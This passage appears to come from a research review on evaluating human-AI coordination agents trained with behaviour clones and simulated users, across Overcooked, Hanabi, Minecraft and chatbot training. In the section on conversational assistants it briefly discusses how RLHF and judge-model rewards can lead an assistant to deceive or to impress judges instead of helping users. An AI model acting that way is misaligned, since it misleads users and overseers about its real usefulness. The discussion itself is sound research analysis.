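For a given action in a given situation, the two clones' probabilities can be written as

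$$\pi_{\text{train}} = \pi_{\text{person}} + b + e_{\text{train}}, \qquad \pi_{\text{test}} = \pi_{\text{person}} + b + e_{\text{test}}.$$

The errors $e$ depend on which games fell in each clone's half of the data. The shared error $b$ comes from the features, network design and recruitment method that the clones have in common. Switching from the training clone to the held-out clone changes $e$ but not $b$.

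In the corridor example, neither half of the recordings would contain many standoffs. The two clones might give way 95 and 93 percent of the time, so an agent that insists on going first would average 9.5 points with one and 9.3 with the other. The developer would conclude that the agent copes well with new partners, but it would average 4 points with real people, who give way 40 percent of the time. Carroll and colleagues report that their human model predicted real people much less well than it predicted the held-out clone, which is what we would expect if the clones share errors.

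Small samples also weaken the test. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, from November 2026, still uses test clones trained on the 2019 recordings. Each clone learns from five games, or three in Forced Coordination. The cooks in Forced Coordination have different jobs, so the clone learns each job from at most three players. None of the agents in the study had trained with a clone, so none could benefit from errors shared by its training partner and the test clone. But testing with a clone of so few players may still rank agents differently than testing with most people would.

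*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) also calls the 2019 data too limited, and adds trained agents as expert test partners. Some of these experts were trained with the methods that the study was comparing. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn that such tests can be unfair because the test partners may resemble those that one of the tested agents trained with.

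Their alternative is to generate test partners with stated preferences. Each partner learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

$$r_w(s,a) = r(s,a) + w \cdot \phi(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary game reward, $\phi$ records which events have just happened, such as someone picking up a dish, and $w$ sets how much the partner likes or dislikes each one. A second agent learns a best response to each partner. Wang and colleagues then select the partners whose best responses differ most, since two partners may behave differently and still call for the same response.

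One method tests agents with simulated partners that have different preferences, and compares each agent's score with that of the best response to the same partner. A score of 60 is good if the best response scores 70 with that partner, but poor if it scores 200. The method needs no recordings of people, so the partners don't inherit a clone's errors, and in Overcooked its results were consistent with those of a trial with people. However, these partners pursue their preferences purposefully, while people also hesitate, misunderstand and change their minds.

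### Hand-written situations

Average scores hide rare failures. A situation that comes up once in 500 games has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a trial of 50 games, but players would meet it about 200 times in 100,000 games. To catch such failures, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* borrows *unit tests* from software engineering, where programmers use them to check a program on specific difficult inputs.

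Each Overcooked-AI test puts the agent in a prepared situation where a person could easily tell what it should do. The agent passes if it does that within a time limit. The researchers ran each test 50 times and varied details such as the players' positions. Two examples are:

- The partner is carrying a soup and insists on a route that the agent is blocking. The agent should get out of the way.
- The partner has stopped moving, as if the player had left the keyboard. The agent should pick up the soup and deliver it. To recognize that the partner is away, it has to remember that the partner has been still for some time.

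The first of these would detect the agent that does not give way in the corridor, even if every available clone steps aside for it.

The researchers compared the pass rates with the average reward the agents earned with 20 human models. Half were held-out clones, and half were planning programs with human-like limits, such as pausing between tasks. The two measures often gave conflicting results. When training games began from situations in recorded human play, the agents passed more tests, but their average reward stayed the same if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with planners. A developer who looked only at the reward would have abandoned a change that made the agents more robust.

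Average reward could also rise without a similar gain in robustness. Agents trained with a mixture of clones and planners earned much more reward than agents trained with clones alone, but passed about as many robustness tests. The researchers think the reward was higher because the 20 partners used to measure it were the same kind of mixture. It probably reflected familiarity with that kind of partner more than an ability to handle new ones.

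None of the trained agents scored above 65 percent. Higher scores were possible, since one of the planning programs passed 86 percent of the tests with unusual situations and 95 percent of those with unusual partners. That program also passed 75 percent of the tests meant to require memory, although it has almost no memory, so passing those tests is weak evidence that an agent has worked out what kind of partner it has.

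Because the designers decide what counts as correct, a clone's errors don't affect the result. But the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, and the researchers left out those where the right action depends on the partner's preferences. This is a bigger limitation in Minecraft, where most of the assistant's decisions depend on a house it cannot see. Some tests would still be possible there. For instance, if the human removes a block that the assistant has just placed, the assistant should not immediately put it back.

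### Stronger stand-ins in Hanabi

Much more data might produce a better test partner. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built test partners for the card game Hanabi from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. Hanabi players see one another's cards but not their own, and give hints about color or rank so that the team can play its cards in the right order. A perfect game scores 25, but three mistakes end the game with a score of 0.

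They first trained clones with a memory of the game so far. These were brittle: in three-player games with copies of themselves, they scored 0 about 71 percent of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues then improved them through self-play, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the clone. The training loss was

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

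where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This serves the same purpose as piKL, but the planning ability ends up in the network, so no search is needed during play. The share of three-player games scoring 0 fell to about 0.3 percent.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the improved partners still played like people by pairing them with the original clones and having them predict moves in unseen human games. In two-player games, the partners predicted 63 percent of moves, 3 to 8 percentage points fewer than the clones. They also gave hints about as often as people did and had similar information about the cards they played. The researchers did not test the partners in games with people. They call such a test the ultimate validation and leave it to future work.

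The challenge also guards against agents that overfit to the test. Participants receive only 3,079 recorded games, and the proxies run on a server that the researchers control. Each participant registers an evaluation in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games.

An agent trained with a clone of the small public data set scored 19.41 on average with the two-player proxies. An agent trained by off-belief learning, which uses no human data and begins with the literal meaning of hints, scored 21.04. An agent trained with a clone of the full data set scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other. Some of that gain may come from a more accurate human model. But the proxies started from clones of the same recordings, so the agent may also have benefited from errors its training clone shared with them, as with a held-out clone in Overcooked.

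### Habits that cloning can lose

Similar averages can hide the loss of an uncommon habit. In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured individual Hanabi conventions. For each card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then took

$$\text{convention gap} = \text{average literal failure probability} - \text{actual failure rate}.$$

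A large gap suggests that the players understood more than the literal content of the hints. In one human convention, players hint about one card to tell their partner to play a different card that has received no hints. When people played such a card right after a color hint about another card, the literal failure probability was 69.6 percent, but only 5.7 percent of the plays failed, a gap of 63.9 percentage points.

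Fukushima and Puphal trained a plain clone on 1,700 of the challenge's public two-player games. It scored 0 in every game with a copy of itself, so they measured it in games with a strong agent trained by off-belief learning. The clone kept the common convention that a color hint often means "play this card now". For newest cards played immediately after such a hint, its gap was 59.9 points, against 56.8 for the trained agent. The table shows less common plays, in partly overlapping categories.

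| Card played | Gap, people | Gap, clone |
|---|---|---|
| After a color hint to another card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| After a rank hint to another card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | 43.2 | −17.6 |

A negative gap means the plays failed more often than the literal calculation predicts. The clone still sometimes played cards without a hint, but apparently at the wrong moments. Each kind of unhinted play made up only about 1 percent of the plays in the public games, so the clone had few examples to learn from. A clone of the trained agent, made with the same method and amount of data, kept most of that agent's pattern of conventions, which suggests the method works when the behavior is common.

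The comparison probably overstates the loss. The people in the table played with other people, while the clone's partner was an agent that rarely uses hints to point to a different card. A real person who expected that convention might have failed with this partner too. Pairing the clone with people who know the convention would show whether the failure comes from the clone or from its partner.

Fukushima and Puphal did not measure the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games and then improved through reinforcement learning. The extra data may well have preserved the rare habits, since clones of the trained agent came closer to the original as the data grew from 1,858 games to 20,000. But the challenge's checks would hardly reveal the loss of a rare habit, because they compare proxies with people on average. Plays after a hint to another card make up only about 2 percent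 of plays in the public games, so a proxy could lose that convention completely and still pass.

### A test procedure

A developer can run these checks in order of cost:

1. Divide the recordings by person before fitting anything, so that nobody's play appears in both the training and the test data. Make at least one test partner by a different method, such as planning or replaying recorded actions.
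2. Run each human model on its own to see whether it can do the task. Compare it with people in specific situations, including uncommon ones, as well as on average.
3. Pair every agent with every human model, including the one it trained with. Divide each score by that of a best response to the same model, and look at the lowest results as well as the average. A low score with an agent's own training partner suggests that training failed, while a high score with that partner and low scores elsewhere suggest that the agent depends on it.
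4. Watch what the agent does to earn its reward, and write tests for partners who respond differently. If it blocks a corridor until the clone moves, test it with a partner who stays put.
5. Keep one test partner out of all these comparisons and use it once, after choosing an agent. Otherwise the choice will favor agents that happen to benefit from that partner's errors.

If the ranking of agents changes from one test partner to another, the developer should test the leading agents with people instead of averaging the rankings. Even a ranking that stays the same across partners can be wrong. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned human study to check whether agents rank in the same order with people as they do with one another.

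## How much real people gain

Trials with people measure what simulated partners can only predict: the difference between the returns people earn with two agents, $A$ and $B$,

$$\Delta = J(\pi_{\text{person}}, \pi_A) - J(\pi_{\text{person}}, \pi_B).$$

If $A$ trained with a clone, what $\Delta$ measures depends on how $B$ trained. If $B$ trained by self-play, $\Delta$ is the gain from training with an imitation of people instead of a copy of the agent. If $B$ trained with many artificial partners or a more elaborate human model, the trial tests whether plain cloning was better than that alternative.

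People differ a lot in skill, so it also matters whether the same people play with both agents. Suppose skill varies between people with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and each person's score varies between games with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If $n$ people play one game with $A$ and another $n$ people play one with $B$, the measured difference has variance $2(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2)/n$. If the same $n$ people play with both agents, skill cancels out and the variance falls to $2\sigma_e^2/n$. With 20 people per agent and both standard deviations at 20 points, the standard error is 8.9 points with different people and 6.3 with the same people. But people improve during the session, so researchers who use the same people have to vary the order of the agents.

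### A clone-trained partner against a self-play partner

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired each with a self-play agent, an agent from population-based training, or the clone-trained agent. Each person played a 400-step game, about a minute long, in each of the five kitchens.

Across all kitchens, people scored more with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the population-trained agent (p < .01). The clone-trained agent did clearly better in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone it trained with was poor, it roughly matched the better of the other two agents.

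In some kitchens, people also scored more with this agent than pairs of people had scored together. This doesn't mean the agent cooperates better than a person, because an agent can act usefully at every step, while people spend much of the game standing still. The human pairs had also played much longer games, so they had no reason to rush to serve a last soup before step 400.

The advantage over self-play was smaller with people than with the held-out clone. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, for instance by staying out of their way. The held-out clone can't learn this, so simulation would exaggerate how badly self-play agents do with people. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings and updated the simulations after the trial but did not repeat the trial itself.

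The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest because the analysis treats about 230 games as independent, although they came from 60 people. If a few unusually good players happened to get the clone-trained agent, each would count up to five times.

The trial also can't separate the effect of training with a humanlike partner from the effect of training with an erratic one. That would have required a fourth agent, trained with a partner that was as erratic as the clone but did not imitate people.

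### The excluded games

Carroll and colleagues inspected the data by hand and removed 41 games, 15 with the clone-trained agent, 15 with the population-trained agent and 11 with the self-play agent. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person mainly watched the agent or got in its way. Participants knew their partner was an AI agent, and the researchers think some of them wanted to see what would make it fail.

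When the uncooperative games were added back to the data, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = .06), while the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant. The evidence for any difference among the three agents also weakened, with the F statistic falling from 6.49 (p ≈ .002) to 4.10 (p ≈ .018).

The average scores changed little, so the extra games mostly added noise. The advantage over self-play remained, but the evidence for it is fragile because it depends on which games are included.

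Leaving out people who weren't trying to cook is reasonable, but some may have stopped cooperating because of how their partner behaved. Someone whose partner keeps ignoring them might get curious or annoyed and start blocking it, and removing that game would hide part of the agent's effect. The numbers of removed games were similar, so there is no sign of a large bias. Still, the exclusions would be more convincing if the rule had been written before the trial and applied by someone who didn't know which agent was playing.

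The curious players may also have found real faults. Gessler and colleagues report that when people vary their behavior while playing with the 2019 agents, including the clone-trained one, the agents may stand in a corner or repeatedly put down and pick up the same onion, even in Cramped Room. The researchers did not count how often this happens, but it suggests that an agent can score well on average with cooperative players and still fail completely when somebody does something unusual.

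### Fictitious Co-Play against a clone

Strouse and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2021, with 114 people recruited on Prolific, another marketplace for online participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, and met every type of agent in a random order. They earned 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, or three to four soups per game. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred.

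The table compares the agents by t-statistic, the difference in average deliveries divided by its standard error. Each agent played about 456 games, so multiplying $t$ by $\sqrt{2/456}$ gives the approximate size of the difference, measured in standard deviations of a single game's score.

| Comparison | t, deliveries | Approximate size | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play over clone-trained | 7.8 | 0.5 | p = .047 |
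| Fictitious Co-Play over self-play | 12.3 | 0.8 | p < .001 |
| Clone-trained over self-play | 4.5 | 0.3 | – |

The clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play is therefore well supported here but modest. If scores were normally distributed, a random game with the clone-trained agent would score higher than a random game with the self-play agent about 58 percent of the time. A random game with Fictitious Co-Play would score higher than one with the clone-trained agent about 64 percent of the time. People's preference for Fictitious Co-Play over the clone-trained agent was much less certain than its lead in deliveries.

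Scores and preferences also didn't match in a comparison with population play, in which 32 agents learn by playing with one another. People delivered about as many soups with the population-play agent as with the clone-trained one, but preferred the clone-trained agent (p = .003). Players can make up for a bad partner by doing more work themselves, so equal scores don't mean two partners are equally pleasant or useful.

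The clone in this trial was trained on very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had, and split them between the training clone and the held-out clone, so each clone learned a kitchen from two or three games. This may explain why the clone-trained agent in 2021 strongly favored one pot in Asymmetric Advantages, while the one in 2019 seemed to use both, as people do. The Fictitious Co-Play agent in 2021 used both pots almost equally.

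In the trial, a large, varied population was a better source of partners than one clone made from a few games, but this doesn't show that variety is better than human data in general.

### When the ranking reversed

Liang and colleagues found the opposite order in 2024. They recruited 80 people on Prolific to play one-minute games with nine agents in random order, in Counter Circuit and a similar kitchen that also has tomatoes. Half of the players said they were new to Overcooked, and scores rose during the session.

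Six of the nine agents matter most here. MEP (Maximum Entropy Population) is a method like Fictitious Co-Play that also rewards the artificial partners for acting unpredictably and differently from one another. GAMMA is the generative model that turns recorded games into new partners.

| Agent's training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
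| MEP population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, from MEP population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, from human games only | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, from MEP population and human games | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

A soup is worth 20 points, so people delivered between one and five soups per game. They scored more than twice as much with the clone-trained agent as with the Fictitious Co-Play agent. The clone-trained agent also scored higher in an earlier evaluation in the same paper, by 62 to 32 in Counter Circuit and 98 to 44 in the tomato kitchen.

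Liang and colleagues used a population of eight self-play agents instead of 32, but that probably explains only part of the reversal. When Strouse and colleagues tested different population sizes with a held-out clone, training with eight agents gave 9.1 deliveries, compared with 10.6 for 32. That loss is far too small to explain a twofold difference, although a small population might do more harm in difficult kitchens like these. Training time may also have contributed, because Liang and colleagues trained the agents that used human data for 150 million steps and the others for 100 million.

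The clone-trained agent's lead also depended on which artificial population the other agent had trained with. The MEP agent beat the clone-trained agent by 23 points in Counter Circuit and trailed it by 21 in the tomato kitchen. The GAMMA agent trained without human data beat it by 28 points in Counter Circuit and matched it in the tomato kitchen. If its artificial partners are varied enough, an agent can therefore cope with an ambiguous recipe without recordings of people.

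Comparing the two GAMMA agents that share an MEP population gives the best estimate of what human data adds. Adding human games raised the score by 10.0 points in Counter Circuit and 4.8 in the tomato kitchen, or about half a soup and a quarter of a soup. If the averages are independent, the first gain is about 2.8 standard errors and the second about 1.2. The extra 50 million training steps may account for some of these gains. So human data probably helped, but much less than the choice of artificial partners did.

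Players' comments suggest why the clone-trained agent lagged in Counter Circuit. One player wrote that the agent "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed" and got in the way. This is what one would expect from an agent trained with a clone that seldom passes onions over the counter, but one comment can't establish the cause.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* tested a clone-trained agent again, in the same two kitchens. The paper's own method, GOAT, uses a frozen GAMMA model to generate partners. A second network searches for the partners with the highest *regret*,

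$$\text{regret} = J(\pi_P,\pi_P) - J(\pi_P,\pi_R),$$

where $\pi_P$ is the generated partner and $\pi_R$ is the agent in training. Regret is high when a partner plays well with a copy of itself but badly with the agent. A partner that simply refuses to cook has no regret, because it also fails with its copy.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* reports a trial in which 40 people each played one round with GOAT and one with each of five other agents. GOAT scored 38 percent more than the previous best method in the tomato kitchen, but its score in Counter Circuit did not differ significantly from GAMMA's. Neither GOAT nor the GAMMA agent in this trial used human data, so the trial adds to the evidence that good artificial partners can replace a clone, but it doesn't test whether GOAT would improve with human games. The trial was also small,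 with 240 games in total, or about 20 per agent in each kitchen if the rounds were evenly divided.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games in the five original kitchens. They scored significantly more with an agent that had trained with varied, imperfect artificial partners than with agents trained by other methods, and they collided with it less. This result and the scores of the MEP and GAMMA agents suggest that self-play in a single kitchen is a weak standard for judging clones. An agent trained with clones may beat a self-play agent and still do worse than one trained with a well-chosen artificial population.

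### Better human models in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues compared two agents that relied on human data. One was an ordinary best response to a clone. The other was piKL3, which trained with a human model improved by piKL, stayed close to human play while learning, and used search during the game.

In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert. The researchers hid everyone's identity behind random usernames and made the agents pause before moving. The table gives average scores out of 25.

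| Players | With a human expert | With the best response to a clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The two agents' overall averages differ by less than half a point, and each has a standard error of about 1.3, so the experiment found no clear benefit from the better human model. Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents were better partners than the human experts, but this is also uncertain. The agents led by 2.2 and 2.6 points, which is only 1.1 and 1.4 standard errors of the difference if the averages are independent, though a paired analysis might be more precise.

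The best response to the clone scored much lower with people than in simulation, averaging 23.2 points with the clone and 16.7 with the 56 players. Part of this drop could be because the agent exploited the clone's errors, and Hu and colleagues suspected overfitting based on the high simulated score alone. But many of the players were weaker than the clone, and a Hanabi team that makes three mistakes scores zero, so the agent would have lost points with them anyway.

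The second experiment reduced that problem by recruiting only experts, who alternated between the agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 over 111 games with the best response to the clone. They reached a perfect score in 31.9 percent of games with piKL3 and 22.5 percent with the best response.

Hu and colleagues report p-values of .097 for the averages and .058 for perfect games. These match one-sided tests, which count only a lead for piKL3 as evidence. Two-sided tests on the same figures would give about .19 and .11. The result is therefore suggestive at best, and it applies to three changes combined, which the researchers did not test separately with people. No agent trained without human data took part, so the experiments can't show how much either agent gained from the recordings.

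### The Minecraft trial

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their building assistants with 16 people. Each person received a different house and built it five times. After a practice round alone, they built it under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions because people build a familiar house faster. They told participants nothing about the assistants.

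Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero closed about 60 percent of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the human expert. People also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with it than when building alone (one-sided p < .05). This is direct evidence that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated person can save real people work on houses not used in its training.

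The assistant's response to corrections particularly impressed participants. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest. Corrections from real people apparently meant roughly the same thing as the human model's corrections in training.

The trial has limits besides its size. Every participant had already built the house once before the comparison, so they had less to figure out than a first-time builder would. Only one person served as the human expert, and another might have been rated differently.

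The trial compared complete training methods, so it doesn't show how much the clone itself contributed. AssistanceZero and the fine-tuned assistant differ in algorithm, objective and training data. The AssistanceZero assistant in the trial had trained with the piKL model based on all 18 sessions, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test assistants trained with other human models on real people. To measure what the recordings contribute, a trial would need at least three AssistanceZero assistants: one trained with a reward-only model, one with a plain clone and one with a piKL model.

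### The trials side by side

| Trial | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, Overcooked, 2019 | 60, one agent type each | Clone-trained, self-play and population-trained agents | Clone-trained agent best overall; lead over self-play p = .01, or .06 with uncooperative games included |
| Strouse and colleagues, Overcooked, 2021 | 114, every agent type | Clone-trained agent, self-play, population play and Fictitious Co-Play | Fictitious Co-Play best; clone-trained agent ahead of self-play and level with population play |
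| Hu and colleagues, Hanabi, 2022 | 56 of all levels | Best response to a clone, piKL3 and human experts | 16.7, 17.2 and 14.5 points; no clear difference between the agents |
| Hu and colleagues, Hanabi, 2022 | Experts, 224 games | Best response to a clone and piKL3 | 21.2 and 22.2 points; not significant |
| Liang and colleagues, Overcooked, 2024 | 80 | Clone-trained agent and eight others | Clone-trained agent ahead of Fictitious Co-Play; GAMMA with human data best, but not clearly ahead of the clone-trained agent in the tomato kitchen |
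| *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Overcooked, 2025 | 40 | GOAT and five others, one of them clone-trained | GOAT 38% above the previous best method in one kitchen, level with GAMMA in the other |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, Minecraft, 2025 | 16, every condition | AssistanceZero, fine-tuned assistant, human expert and no assistant | Helpfulness 3.1, 1.7 and 4.0; fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone |
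| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Overcooked, 2026 | 40 | Varied, imperfect artificial partners and other methods | Varied, imperfect partners better (p < .001) |

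## Cloned users for training conversational assistants

Researchers had very few recordings from which to clone cooks and builders, but people have already typed millions of messages to chatbots. Developers can fit a model to the human side of those conversations and let an assistant practice with it. They can also prompt a language model to act as a user, without using the recorded conversations.

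### Conversation as an assistance game

The parts of the Minecraft game all have counterparts in a conversation:

| Part of the game | Minecraft | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Human's action | Placing or breaking a block | The next message |
| Hidden goal | The house | The user's intent |
| Assistant's evidence | Both players' actions so far | The messages so far |
| Reward | Drop in the number of edits still needed | Score from a judge model |

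Laidlaw and colleagues argued in 2025 that assistance games are a promising alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models. RLHF trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. This rewards looking good to the rater, which can give the model an incentive to deceive. In an assistance game, the assistant benefits from finding out what the user wants, such as by asking a question. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea only in Minecraft, where a program can compute the reward exactly.

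A program can't compute how well a conversation met someone's needs. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use two language models as judges. Each judge reads the intent and the whole conversation and gives a score from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. The assistant never sees the intent. If $z$ is the intent, $u_t$ the user's messages and $a_t$ the assistant's replies, training maximizes

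$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(z, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_n, a_n)\big].$$

The incentive to deceive can return here, because an assistant may learn to impress the judges instead of helping the user. The user's intent is also a less reliable target than a Minecraft blueprint, because Suh and colleagues had a language model summarize it from each complete recorded conversation. The summary may therefore include wishes that the person formed only after reading the replies.

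### Cloning a user and prompting one

To make a clone, Suh and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. After they removed duplicates, conversations in other languages and frequently copied prompts, about 269,000 conversations remained for training. They split the data by user, so no one's messages appeared in both the training and the test sets. The fine-tuning minimizes

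$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log \pi\big(u_t \mid z, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the users' messages. The assistant's replies are part of the input but not of the loss. This is behavior cloning, with the conversation so far as the situation and the next message as the action. Deciding to stop is also an action, so the clone learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

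A model can instead be prompted to play a user. The prompt describes how people behave, for example that they make vague requests and sometimes make mistakes, but no training loss compares the model's messages with what a person wrote. Although the model has learned from human text in general, its later training taught it to be a clear and cooperative assistant, and those habits carry over when it plays a user.

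Fine-tuning raised the probability that the 14-billion-parameter model typically gave to the next token in a real user's message from about 13 percent to about 24 percent. When the clone repeated its previous message, Suh and colleagues discarded the repetition and sampled again with slightly more randomness, much as Carroll and colleagues forced a stuck cook to make a random move.

### Changing only the simulated user

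Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with the clone and three with role-played users based on the same language model:

- The *basic* role-player writes every message, including the opening one.
- The *seeded* role-player starts from a real person's opening message and writes the rest.
- The *persona* role-player also starts from a real message, and draws a personality for each conversation, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

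The clone starts from real opening messages too. Every training run used the same starting assistant (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct), judges and training algorithm.

The algorithm, GRPO, is related to PPO but compares conversations within a group. For each intent, the assistant holds five conversations with the simulated user. If $R_i$ is the judges' score for conversation $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_5)}.$$

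Training compares five conversations at a time and makes the replies in those that scored above the group's average more likely. All five use the same persona, since otherwise an assistant could get credit for being assigned an easygoing user. Each assistant trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations of at most five exchanges.

The researchers then recruited 283 people on Prolific to write a blog post, creative piece or personal statement. Participants picked a topic they knew something about. At each turn, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

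The table gives win rates against the assistant from before this training, counting ties as half a win. It also includes WildBench, a test built from 1,024 real WildChat conversations that were not in the training data. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and language models check that reply against about 11 requirements specific to the conversation.

| Simulated user in training | Wins, people | Wins, WildBench | Requirements met, WildBench |
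|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | – | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 50.6% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Seeded role-player | – | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Persona role-player | – | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Clone | 58.1% | 68.4% | 61.5% |

People noticed no improvement in the assistant after it was trained with the basic role-player. They preferred the clone-trained assistant both to the initial one (95 percent interval for the win rate, 54.3 to 61.8 percent) and to the role-player-trained one (win rate 57.3 percent, interval 53.4 to 61.1). This is good evidence that cloning real users can produce an assistant that people like better. The gain is modest, since people still preferred the initial assistant in about four out of ten comparisons.

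The human study doesn't isolate the effect of cloning, however, because the basic role-player, besides not being a clone, also invents the opening message. On WildBench, the clone-trained assistant met 7.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic role-player, and 4.9 points more than the one trained with the seeded role-player. Real opening messages may account for more than a third of the 7.9-point advantage. No participants tried the assistants trained with the seeded or persona role-players, so it is unclear how much of the gain with people came from the opening messages.

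WildBench may also favor the clone because it learned from users of the same service. The clone-trained assistant's win rate was about ten points lower with the Prolific participants, who were a separate group, but their tasks were also different.

On WildBench, the assistant trained with the clone had its largest leads over the one trained with the basic role-player in creative writing, role-playing and editing, at 10 to 13 percentage points. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. That makes sense, since a correct proof or working program depends more on the assistant's skill than on how it deals with the user.

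### What the human study leaves open

Neither test had one assistant write every reply in a conversation with a person. On WildBench, the earlier replies came from another model. In the human study, each conversation contained whichever replies the participant had preferred, so an assistant often had to continue from its rival's replies. This makes the comparison at each turn fairer, but it does little to measure the benefit of asking a useful question that leads to a better draft three turns later.

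The study also measured preference rather than success. Participants didn't submit the personal statement or publish the blog post, and nobody graded the finished text. Some chose a reply because it was longer or had bold headings. A reply can be more pleasant to read without saving its reader any work. The Minecraft trial, by contrast, also counted the actions people had to take.

The assistants were much smaller than the leading models of 2026. A larger one may already handle vague requests well and gain less from practice with a clone, or it may be better at finding the clone's errors. Suh and colleagues trained only one 3-billion-parameter assistant with each simulated user. Their margins of error account for differences between participants and conversations but not between training runs, so a second run could have come out somewhat better or worse.

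### Larger simulators

Fitting larger models to the same messages gave better training partners. Assistants trained with clones of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the initial assistant on WildBench in 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 percent of comparisons, respectively. The larger clones also predicted users' messages more accurately. In Minecraft and in simulated driving, the most accurate or most human-like model was not always the best partner, but those comparisons were between different kinds of models. Among clones made in the same way, prediction accuracy may be a more useful guide to which will be the best partner, although the evidence here comes from only three clones.

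Larger role-players helped much less, possibly because stronger language models write more fluently than many real users. With personas, the original role-player led to a win rate of 61.3 percent. Replacing its language model with the newer Qwen3 gave 60.0 percent at 14 billion parameters and 63.3 percent at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues conclude that larger role-players bring no significant gain. This is slightly too strong, because the assistant trained with the larger Qwen3 role-player beat the one trained with the smaller in 53.3 percent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. However, the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter clone beat the larger role-player's assistant in 57.4 percent of comparisons.

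### Swapping the simulated users

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. One was a held-out clone, fitted to later WildChat conversations with newer OpenAI models. The table gives the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100.

| Test user | Initial assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with clone |
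|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Seeded role-player | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Clone | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out clone | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

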